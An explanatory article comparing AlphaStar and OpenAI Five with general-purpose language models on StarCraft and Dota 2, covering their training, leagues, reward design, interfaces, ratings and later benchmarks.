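# Specialised game agents and general-purpose language models on the same games: AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and what came after

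## The games, the two kinds of player and the terms of the comparison

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are programs that play video games at the level of top human players. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar for the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a team game. Each is a specialised agent, a system that can only play the one game it was trained on. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose. Their makers train them for many kinds of task, from translation to programming. Nobody built them to play StarCraft, but researchers and hobbyists have tried them on it.

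In 2019 two specialised agents, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, respectively reached the highest league of StarCraft II and beat the Dota 2 world champions. In 2026 general-purpose models, which have a far wider range of abilities, played StarCraft in real time, and Swerdlow found in *Brood War Bench* that none of them was better than a beginner.

### StarCraft and Dota 2

StarCraft is a science-fiction war game made by the American company Blizzard Entertainment. AI researchers use two versions, StarCraft: Brood War from 1998 and StarCraft II from 2010. In the usual match, two players compete, each commanding one of three species, or "races". *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, describes the Terrans as having versatile units, the Protoss as having expensive and sturdy ones, and the Zerg as having cheap ones that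 swamp an opponent. A player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the match.

In StarCraft, both players give orders at the same time, and the game continues even when they give none. Brood War updates 24 times a second, so the position can change every 42 milliseconds, whereas a chess position stays the same while a player thinks, possibly for several minutes. A "fog of war" hides whatever is out of sight of a player's own units, so players have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the newer game to AI research, gives the length of a typical match as a few minutes to an hour. Choices made in the first minutes, such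 as which buildings to put up, may pay off or fail only when the armies meet much later.

StarCraft II has a built-in AI opponent that follows hand-written rules. It has ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheat by using extra resources or vision. Researchers often test new players against it because it runs fast and provides a common standard for comparison. However, its strategies are narrow and easy to exploit, so beating it is weaker evidence of skill than beating people.

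Dota 2, which the American company Valve released in 2013, puts two teams of five on a square map with a base in each of two opposite corners. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the enemy base (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Computer-controlled soldiers march towards each base throughout the match, and heroes collect gold by killing them and spend it on equipment. As in StarCraft, play runs in real time, and each team sees only what lies near its own units and buildings. A match takes about 45 minutes. The largest difference from StarCraft is that a Dota 2 player usually controls a single hero, while a StarCraft player may command up to 200 units and run a whole economy.

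StarCraft players divide their skill into macro and micro. Macro is running the economy and production. Every unit takes up some of a limited supply, and a Terran player raises the limit by building supply depots. A player who reaches the limit cannot train more soldiers until another depot is ready, however much money they have, so good macro includes ordering depots in advance. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023) use the share of time a player spends at the limit as a measure of bad macro.

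Micro is steering individual units, especially in fights. A standard example is "kiting", in which a soldier with a gun shoots at a pursuer that can attack only at close range, runs while the gun reloads, then turns and shoots again. Done well, this kills the pursuer before it lands a blow. But the player must give two well-timed commands for each shot, for as long as the chase lasts.

The two skills operate on very different timescales. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a strategic plan in StarCraft holds for about three minutes and a decision about a single unit in battle for about one second. A player that needs ten seconds for each decision could still order its depots in time, but it would be too slow to kite.

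### How the players learn

Both kinds of player are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs by some measure. The two kinds differ mostly in what they train on.

In imitation learning, the network sees positions from recorded human games and learns to predict what the human did next. AlphaStar began this way, training on 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). In reinforcement learning, the network plays, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. AlphaStar's basic reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the match. OpenAI Five also received smaller rewards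 during the match for things like gold and kills.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI Five started from random weights and learned without any data from human games. OpenAI (2018) reported that in the first matches the heroes walked aimlessly around the map. After several days of training, the agent had learned basic human strategies.

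A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It produces its output one token at a time, so any reasoning it writes out before acting takes time. That delay matters a good deal in a real-time game, though not in an essay. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as records of StarCraft matches.

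A language model takes in text or images and returns text. To play a game, it needs a harness, which is software that feeds it the state of the game, offers it tools and carries out its commands. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) gave ten models a harness with a text editor, a memory tool, helper agents, and tools to play practice games and read transcripts of them. The models had an hour to write a bot, a program that plays StarCraft without further help from the model. People have written StarCraft bots for many years, and bots written by language models run in the same way.

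### What a rating measures

Comparisons between players usually rest on ratings, numbers fitted to wins and losses. The best-known system is Elo, which originated in chess. If one player has the rating R1 and the other R2, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400))

Suppose the first player has 1,900 points and the second 1,500. The exponent is −400/400, or −1. Ten to the power −1 is 0.1, so P is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A player with a 400-point lead should therefore win ten games for every one it loses. Equal ratings give a probability of one half.

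The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone would change no prediction. Whoever fits the ratings therefore has to choose an arbitrary zero point, and the AlphaStar paper uses different ones on different scales. On one scale, a bot that never acts is rated zero and the built-in AI at its "Elite" level has an Elo of 603. On another, which tracks AlphaStar's training, the Elite AI is rated zero.

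Human StarCraft II players have a third kind of number, the Match Making Rating (MMR), which Blizzard's online service Battle.net uses to pair opponents. A gap in MMR converts to a chance of winning on a different curve. By Vinyals and colleagues' approximation, a lead of 400 MMR points means a 76% chance of winning, or odds of about 3 to 1. Reading MMR as Elo would badly overstate the gap between two players.

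Even on a common scale, ratings from different fields of players would not be directly comparable, because a rating describes results against particular opponents. Some StarCraft strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no single number can express that. A player whose style happens to suit the field therefore looks stronger than it would in another. The general level of the field matters even more, since a player can win every game against weak opponents. In Swerdlow's tournament, where the language models played only one another, the first-placed model won all 18 of its games, but Swerdlow judged that a human beginner with one crude early attack would have beaten every model there.

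McPheeters ran into a version of this problem within weeks. The first edition of the StarSkirmish test fitted Elo ratings to a field of 62 bots, 50 of them written by the language models under test, so each new generation of models would have changed the field. The next edition, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, dropped Elo in October 2026 and scored each bot by its plain win rate against a fixed list of 13 opponents. That makes scores easier to compare over time, though they only measure performance against those 13.

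### Four ways of being specialised

A player can be specialised to a game in four separate ways, and to a different degree in each, so it can fall between "specialised" and "general-purpose". Its weights may come from training on that game. Engineers may have built its interface (the form in which it receives the state of the game, and the set of commands it can give) for the game. Its harness may contain rules, scripts or advice for playing. Its training text may have described the game, through guides, forum posts or match commentary.

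AlphaStar's weights are about as specialised as a player's can be. All 139 million were trained on StarCraft II, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each race. DeepMind presented an earlier, narrower version in *AlphaStar* (January 2019), which had trained only for matches of Protoss against Protoss on a single map. AlphaStar also uses a custom interface, which gives it a list of units and their attributes instead of the picture a human sees, and takes structured commands instead of mouse and keyboard input.

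AlphaStar's harness did very little. One layer of software limited how fast AlphaStar could act, which held it back, and no script made decisions for it. OpenAI Five had more help, since hand-written rules chose the order in which its heroes bought equipment and controlled the courier that delivered it. AlphaStar learned from recorded games and from games it played itself, without any training text.

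Vinyals and colleagues describe the methods behind AlphaStar as general-purpose techniques that could in principle work in other complex domains. DeepMind specialised the trained agent and its interface for StarCraft.

Ma and colleagues built TextStarCraft II, an environment in which a language model plays from a text summary. They tested GPT-4 and several other commercial models with their weights unchanged, so in that respect the models were generalists, but the interface and scripts around them were made for StarCraft. The interface turned the match into short written reports on resources, units, buildings, work in progress, research and visible enemies. The model replied with macro commands, such as to train a unit or research a technology. Python scripts handled the micro, including where to place buildings and which enemies to shoot, so the model never had to kite. *LLMs Are Not Good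 Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same interface, describes it as a move away from micro towards high-level strategy.

Advice in the prompt, the instructions that the harness sends to the model, can matter as much as scripts. Ma and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-3.5, with two prompts against level five of the built-in AI. It won none of its games with a simple prompt and half with a longer one that led it through an overview of the situation, an analysis, a plan and a decision. It would be odd to call the model a better generalist with the longer prompt, since part of what it gained was an experienced player's routine that someone else had written down.

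The commercial models were also specialised through their training text, far more than AlphaStar was. They had never trained to win at StarCraft but could answer questions about it. Ma and colleagues asked four of them about the game's races, standard openings and counter-strategies, and had experts of Grandmaster level, the top league, grade the answers without knowing which model had written them. The experts rated GPT-4 highest. The models understood the basics reasonably well but had more trouble with the order in which buildings unlock one another and with the supply limit, both of which matter for good macro.

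A fine-tuned language model falls between the two kinds of player. Ma and colleagues took Qwen 1.8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on logs of GPT-3.5 playing in TextStarCraft II. This was imitation learning, as in AlphaStar's first stage, but the model imitated another language model. It won five of ten games against a human in the Gold league, a middling rank, and none of ten against a Grandmaster. The training made the model more specialised, and its play was narrow, with the fine-tuned models mostly relying on mass-producing one kind of unit, the Protoss Stalker. Scripts still fought the model's battles against the Gold player, so the even score reflects both the model and the scripts.

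## How AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were trained, and what they won

A match of StarCraft or Dota 2 involves thousands of decisions and has one result, so an agent that learns only from wins and losses gets little information about which decisions were good. DeepMind and OpenAI both used reinforcement learning through self-play but had to supplement it. DeepMind mainly added records of human games, and OpenAI added a table of smaller rewards written by team members who knew Dota 2.

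### AlphaStar: learning to imitate

The 971,000 recorded games came from players with an MMR above 3,500, the top 22% on Battle.net. Vinyals and colleagues summarised the player's strategy in each recording as z, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made and the types of unit, building and upgrade that appeared during the match. They gave the network z as an extra input 90% of the time and withheld it the other 10%, so the network could play a requested opening or choose its own.

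DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200 MMR. In matches of Protoss against Protoss, this raised its win rate against the Elite level of the built-in AI from 87% to 96%. On Battle.net, the agents averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84% of ranked human players. This was a good result for agents trained only by imitation, but it was close to the bottom of the skill range of the players they had learned from.

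### The league

In plain self-play, an agent keeps playing against its latest version. In StarCraft, this can make it cycle through the same strategies. Suppose an early attack beats a greedy economic opening, the greedy opening beats a cautious defence, and the cautious defence beats the early attack. An agent that only has to beat its latest self can switch from one to the next indefinitely, forgetting how to handle the ones it dropped.

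Vinyals and colleagues saw this forgetting in a small experiment. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of a method that mixed in games against past versions. But the plain self-play agent's win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixed method.

An older remedy, fictitious self-play, has the agent play all its past versions equally often. That avoids the cycles, but it wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. DeepMind's variant, prioritised fictitious self-play, favours the opponents that give the agent trouble. If x_B is the agent's probability of beating opponent B, the probability of choosing B for the next game is

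P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over every candidate opponent C. The function f sets the preference. DeepMind's default was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. It sometimes used f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

Suppose an agent beats its three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and p is 2. The weights under the default rule are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by 0.90 gives the share of games the agent plays against that opponent. The other columns are calculated the same way.

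| Agent's chance of winning | Share of games, equal choice | Share of games, (1 − x)² | Share of games, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Under the default rule, the agent plays 71% of its games against the opponent that usually beats it. This is useful because only one of several hundred past players may have a strong counter-strategy. If the agent chose all opponents equally often, it would rarely meet that player and could keep a high average win rate without learning to beat it. But an agent can waste its games on opponents that are far too strong for it, so DeepMind used the x(1 − x) rule for struggling agents.

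DeepMind trained twelve agents at the same time in what it called the league. Three were main agents, one for each race, which later played people. They played 35% of their games as plain self-play, 50% as prioritised fictitious self-play against all the past players in the league, and 15% against past main agents that they could no longer beat and against old exploiters.

The other nine agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents and could rely on one trick, since they did not have to be good at StarCraft in general. Six league exploiters trained against the whole league, looking for strategies that none of its members could beat. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or reached a time limit, the software saved a frozen copy for the other agents to train against. Main exploiters then restarted from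 the imitation-only weights, while league exploiters did so a quarter of the time.

In another small experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Among them, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. This means the newer main agents generally beat the older ones, while the exploiters remained specialists. Google DeepMind (2019) noted that this league started only from imitation-trained agents and reused none from earlier experiments.

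### Why AlphaStar kept needing human games

Reinforcement learning can trap an agent in the strategies it already knows. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, so training pushes it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. DeepMind used the human games to counter this throughout the reinforcement learning. It penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-only agent. In some games, the main agents also received a strategy summary z from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it.

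Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data contributed. They used only Protoss-versus-Protoss games on a single map, with far less training than in the full league.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
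| The same, with the strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

The built-in AI's Very Easy level scored 418 on this scale, so the agent without human data was worse than an opponent meant for complete beginners. A longer run might have done better. When the agent started from the imitation weights, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the improvement came from keeping the agent close to human play while it learned.

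AlphaStar also learned a value function, a running estimate of how the match would end. DeepMind's training method compared this estimate with what happened to measure whether an action had helped. During training, the value function also received information from the opponent's side of the game. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. AlphaStar did not need the value function when it played people, so it gained no hidden information from it. Another training rule, which reinforced stretches of play that went better than estimated, accounted for nine percentage points of the 82%.

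Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, for a total of 384 across the league. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once and learned from about 50,000 steps per second. Over 44 days, that was roughly 190 billion steps per agent, with each step used twice. Once trained, an agent needed only a single high-end consumer graphics card to play.

### AlphaStar on Battle.net

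DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net's European server under anonymous account names. Its opponents had agreed to take part, and the usual matchmaking system paired them with AlphaStar and chose the maps. The imitation-only agent played 30 games for each race. The agent from day 27 of the league played 60 games and ranked in the top 0.5% of players. DeepMind stopped that test while the ratings were still rising, because the agent had lost its anonymity after 50 games. The final agent then played 30 games for each race.

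| Race | Imitation only (MMR) | Final agent (MMR) |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

All three final agents reached Grandmaster level. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 players active enough to be placed in a Battle.net league.

The final agent played from several accounts at once, so DeepMind calculated its ratings itself, by finding the MMR that made the observed results most likely under Blizzard's formula. To check the method, DeepMind applied it to the last 200 matches of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, and got 6,334, almost identical to the 6,336 that Battle.net reported.

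TLO, a professional, was rated 59 points above the Protoss agent, the best of AlphaStar's three agents. By Blizzard's formula, TLO would have about a 54% chance of beating it, so AlphaStar played at roughly a professional level. The test doesn't show that it was better than the best humans, although an earlier version with looser limits had won all ten games of its 2018 matches against TLO and another professional.

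Thirty games per race is also a small sample. AlphaStar played anonymously, and opponents who did not know which account it used could not study it and plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it. OpenAI ran a test that came closer to measuring this.

### OpenAI Five: self-play with a hand-written reward

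OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one network with about 159 million weights, and each copy controlled one hero. The agent played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions, without a league like AlphaStar's. OpenAI randomised parts of the games, such as the heroes and the equipment they bought, to prepare the agent for a variety of situations.

OpenAI Five learned using an existing method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like AlphaStar's method, PPO compares results with a value function and makes actions that did better than expected more likely. It also limits the size of each update. With OpenAI's setting, an update got no further credit for changing an action's probability by more than 20%. This helps keep a long training run stable, because one lucky or unlucky stretch of play could otherwise distort the network badly.

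Berner and colleagues list about two dozen rewards used to train OpenAI Five, chosen at the start of the project and left mostly unchanged. A win was worth 5 points to each hero on the team. Each unit of gold was worth 0.006, and a hero that died lost 1 point. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6, more than the win. But heroes become much stronger during a match and collect rewards faster, so OpenAI multiplied every reward except the win by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, the barracks was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3 points, while the win was still worth 5. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.

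A setting called team spirit controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was m, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τm

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so that m is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the real goal, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes it harder to learn whose action earned the reward. OpenAI started with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training.

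These rewards mostly made learning faster. In a small experiment that rewarded only wins and losses, the agent still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently. Its TrueSkill rating reached 155, compared with 0 for random play, about 100 for the scripted opponent and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. This suggests that an agent could have learned Dota 2 from the final result alone, at least to a modest level, though it would have taken far more games.

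The agent also had to value rewards that were still some way off. Its training discounted each future reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, which gives a rough planning horizon of

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives about three minutes. When OpenAI took an agent trained with that horizon and continued training with longer ones, its win rate improved, up to the longest horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

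The largest difference from earlier projects was scale. OpenAI Five learned from batches of about 2 million frames every 2 seconds. At their largest, the batches held 2.9 million steps, or about 109 hours of play. Up to 1,536 GPUs updated the weights, and up to 172,800 CPUs ran the games.

The data also had to be fresh. Early in the project, the machines played a whole match before sending in their data. By then the network had been updated thousands of times, and the data was often useless or even harmful. In the final system they sent data after every 34 seconds of play. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

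### Surgery and the second run

OpenAI Five's training run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. During that time, Valve kept releasing new versions of Dota 2, and OpenAI kept changing the network and giving it control of more of the game. Restarting after every change would have been too slow and expensive, so OpenAI modified the trained network and continued training, a procedure it called surgery. It did this successfully more than twenty times, or about once every two weeks.

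The engineers wanted the modified network to play exactly as the old one had. To add neurons to a layer, they gave them random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The new neurons then had no effect at first, and training changed the zero weights wherever the extra capacity helped. They added new inputs in the same way. The method was less exact for the network's memory, which OpenAI doubled in August 2018, raising the total from about 44 million weights to 157 million. For that change, OpenAI used small random weights and checked that the agent's skill did not drop.

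New actions were harder to add. Dota 2 has a "buyback" option, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. At first, a script decided when to use it. When OpenAI handed that decision to the network all at once, the network used buyback badly, and the rest of its play began adapting to games in which everyone used buyback badly. OpenAI then introduced such changes in a small share of the training games and slowly raised that share. Removing things was even harder, and the final network kept some obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values.

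OpenAI found a drawback of surgery by training a second agent, Rerun, from random weights. Rerun used the final version of the game, the network and the training settings from the start. After two months and about a fifth of the computing used to train OpenAI Five, it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

For Rerun, OpenAI discarded the first agent's weights but kept the training method, and got a better player with a fifth of the computing. That figure leaves out the ten months of trial and error with the first agent that produced Rerun's settings.

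### What OpenAI Five won

In August 2018, about two months into training, OpenAI Five lost two of three games against Team Secret and then both of its games at The International, Dota 2's world championship. From October on, it won all twelve of its recorded games against professional teams. The last two, on April 13, 2019, were against OG, the reigning world champions, and lasted 38 and 21 minutes. With that 2–0 win, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport.

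The match limited the teams to 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, and OpenAI removed four items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts decided which abilities OpenAI Five's heroes improved and which items they kept ready for use.

The small hero pool probably favoured OpenAI Five. Each team picks five heroes before a match, and 17 heroes allow 4,900,896 pairs of teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion for all 117 heroes. The smaller number let OpenAI estimate the agent's chance of winning for every pair. Its drafting program then picked heroes by assuming the opponent would always make the best reply. The agent had also trained on the small pool, while OG's players had spent their careers choosing from the full set. In the first game, OG's first pick raised the agent's estimated chance of winning from 53% to 65%. These estimates came from games between copies of the agent,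 so they may not have been accurate against humans.

From April 18 to 21, OpenAI let anyone play against the agent online to see whether people could find a way to exploit it. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. In 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play had begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them, so 13 of the victories went to teams that had already beaten it. These teams were a tiny minority of those who played during the four-day event, which is decent evidence that the agent had no weakness that was easy to find. It is weaker evidence of what a professional team could have found in a month of practice.

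### Narrow weights and reusable methods

Neither network could play another game, because its inputs and outputs fitted only its own. Changes to their own games also caused problems. A few weeks before AlphaStar's Battle.net test, Blizzard updated the set of maps in use. DeepMind did not retrain the agent, and restricted it to the four maps in the new set of seven that it had already trained on. OpenAI had to move its agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG, which it could do only by continuing to train the existing weights.

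The training methods were much less tied to one game. PPO was not designed for Dota 2, and OpenAI also used Rapid, its training software, for a robotic hand. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the league and its rule for choosing opponents would work in any multiplayer setting. They are more cautious about how widely the use of human data would apply. Imitation requires a large collection of expert games, which many domains lack, and someone who knew StarCraft had to choose what the strategy summaries included.

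Berner and colleagues conjecture that their methods can solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. That is easy for a video game but much harder for most tasks in the physical world.

### The same recipe on small budgets

Later projects have used self-play to build strong specialised agents at a small fraction of the cost. In Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces from each other, earlier attempts had cost millions of dollars without reaching the level of top humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that cost a few thousand dollars and plays far better than top humans. Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, it combined self-play with search during the game,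 examining possible continuations before it moved.

Generals.io, a simple real-time strategy game on a grid, is closer to StarCraft. Each player builds an army and tries to capture the opponent's general. Straka and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* presents an agent that reached first place among more than 5,000 players on the public ladder. They trained it on a modest budget, without imitation, extra rewards for progress or a league-like population of agents. In this game, neither DeepMind's main addition to self-play nor OpenAI's was necessary. Generals.io has far fewer kinds of decision than StarCraft II, so the result doesn't settle whether a StarCraft agent could also do without them.

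*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project, reports, however, that the agent trained for 260 billion steps, more than the roughly 190 billion for each AlphaStar agent. The steps were much simpler, and the project had made its simulator 10,000 times faster. The finished agent won 199 games and lost 70 against the two best human players.

In October 2026, self-play training on a home computer worked on a full commercial strategy game, Warcraft III, an older Blizzard game that plays much like StarCraft. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reported that a Reddit user called ToraxXx had used one desktop computer and no human strategies to train an agent that beat the "insane" level of the game's built-in AI in 90% of games. That level cheats by seeing the whole map and receiving double the normal income.

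The agent read numbers such as the positions and health of units, which takes far less computing than processing the screen image. During training, the software kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half of its games. This follows the same reasoning as DeepMind's x(1 − x) rule, which gives the most weight to opponents the agent beats half the time.

This result is much weaker than AlphaStar's. The built-in AI follows a script, and the agent had practised against that same script, so the 90% is little evidence of how it would do against a good human player. But more people can now attempt such a project. ToraxXx said that training an agent like this had until recently been a "big time investment", and mentioned efforts to make the game run faster, possibly with the help of coding agents.

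## What each player sees and which commands it can give

The Warcraft III agent read the positions and health of units as numbers, while a human has to find them on a screen. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the language models all had similar help, in different forms. Any such interface can be described by what information the player receives, how precise its commands can be, and which tasks scripts do for it.

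The kind of problem a game poses can depend on what a player sees and which commands it can give. David Choi (2020), a co-first author of the AlphaStar paper who worked on the agent's interface, examines this in *AlphaStar*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. For example, even though the pieces move the same way, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search if there is no time limit, and a problem of writing efficient programs, with hardly any room for planning, if the limit is one microsecond. Choi argues that interfaces are even harder to design for modern video games, because any departure from the way humans play can distort the game and remove what made it interesting to AI researchers.

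### AlphaStar: a list of units and a four-part action

At each step, AlphaStar received an overview map and a list of all the units it could observe, with their attributes. The fog of war still applied, so AlphaStar had to scout. But Vinyals and colleagues note that the list included information that humans have to infer or remember. It showed units that stood behind others on the screen, the armour upgrades of visible enemy units, and the time before a unit could attack again, which would help with tactics such as kiting.

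AlphaStar replied with an action made up of four choices:

- **Type:** what to do, out of several hundred options such as moving, attacking or building a worker.
- **Units:** which of its own units should do it, in any combination.
- **Target:** a point on the map or a unit.
- **Delay:** how long to wait before observing the game and acting again.

Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions at about 10^26 per step, largely because each action combines several choices. A player with 40 units can select a group of them in 2^40 ways, or about 1.1 trillion, and can target any of 65,536 points on the map's 256 × 256 grid. No network could score every combination separately, so AlphaStar made the choices one at a time, with each depending on the ones before it.

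How the network made these choices strongly affected its results. DeepMind trained several versions by imitation and tested them against the Elite level of the built-in AI. The simplest version had a win rate of 0%. Adding the choice of delay raised this to 7%, and adding a pointer network, a component that picks units directly from the list, raised it to 36%. Two changes to how the network processed the units and the map then raised it to 87%.

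The version that played on Battle.net also had a camera interface. Like a human player's screen, it gave AlphaStar a limited view of the map that it could move. For enemy units outside the view, the list gave only the owner, type and position. Enemy units that were currently cloaked (invisible) appeared in the list only if they were inside the view. Some commands, such as placing a building, needed a target inside the view. Moving the camera counted as an action, so AlphaStar had to use some of its limited actions to look around.

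The match with human play was still rough. AlphaStar could target points outside the camera view more accurately than a human can. It was less accurate than a human inside the view, because it used the same grid for the whole map. It could also select any set of units, wherever they were. Humans do this with control groups, which are saved selections recalled with a key and are less flexible. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its extra abilities, and they attribute this to its training on human games.

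### What the camera cost AlphaStar

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against TLO and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. This version had no camera restriction, so it could see every visible part of the map in full detail at once. TLO was also playing a race other than his usual one. In January 2019, a prototype with a camera interface lost a live follow-up game to MaNa.

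The camera prototype's loss to MaNa is consistent with the camera making AlphaStar weaker, but it isn't enough to measure how much. It was a single game, the prototype was a different agent from the ones that had won, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar.

DeepMind also ran a more controlled test, with agents trained only by imitation. An agent without the camera interface won 96% of its games against the Elite AI, and one with it won 87%. That nine-point difference is as large as the gain from fine-tuning on games by the strongest players.

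This is decent evidence that the camera made the game harder, but the size of the effect may not carry over to the final agent. Reinforcement learning gave that agent far more practice at deciding where to look, and its opponents were much stronger than the Elite AI. The final agent still reached Grandmaster level with the camera interface. TLO, who advised DeepMind on fairness and is an author of the paper, noticed the restriction during play. He said that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar "doesn't always catch everything at the same time".

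Choi's thesis also includes an evaluation that DeepMind carried out after the research for the Nature paper, using matches at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that AlphaStar defeated the StarCraft II world champion there, but doesn't give a score or the conditions. A win over a champion would be good evidence of AlphaStar's strength but weak evidence about the interface's effect, because measuring that effect requires comparing two interfaces, as in the test against the Elite AI.

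### OpenAI Five: 16,000 numbers and four scripts

OpenAI Five read the game through Valve's interface for people who write bots. At each step, every hero's network received about 16,000 numbers. Most of them described up to 189 units, including each unit's position, the direction it faced, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 steps. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog of war, the interface repeated the information from the last time the hero was visible.

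OpenAI Five had no camera. Its network received everything its team could see at every step, whereas a human has to click on parts of the map and open menus to find the same information. Berner and colleagues write that they took care to include only information available to humans and do not believe the differences seriously bias the comparison. AlphaStar's camera test gives some reason to doubt this, but having to move a camera might be less of a handicap in Dota 2, where a player usually controls one hero.

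Scripts also estimated some of the inputs, such as how many soldiers were attacking a given unit, which the game doesn't show directly and a human would have to work out. All five copies of the network received nearly identical inputs, so each one had the information its teammates were using.

To act, the network chose a primary action, such as moving, attacking or using an ability, and up to three details. These were a short delay, a target unit, and an offset on a 9 × 9 grid for abilities aimed at a place. With at most 30 primary actions, 4 delays, 189 units and 81 offsets, the number of combinations is

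30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

Most of OpenAI Five's actions were impossible at any given moment. In the two games against OG, the average number of available actions ranged from about 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero. This is far fewer than AlphaStar's 10^26, partly because each copy of the network controlled one hero and never had to choose a group of units. Hand-written filters removed primary actions that could not work, such as using an ability that was still recharging.

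Scripts made four kinds of decision for OpenAI Five:

- **Abilities:** which of a hero's abilities to improve as it gained levels. The script followed a fixed order.
- **Purchases:** which items to buy. The script followed a fixed order for lasting equipment and replaced items such as healing supplies when a hero used them up.
- **Item slots:** which six items a hero kept ready for use. The script roughly chose the most valuable ones.
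- **The courier:** when and where the team's delivery unit carried items.

The network did have some influence on purchases. It predicted how rich each hero would be at the end of the match compared with its teammates, and the script used these predictions to decide who should buy items for the whole team. In human teams, the poorest heroes usually buy those items.

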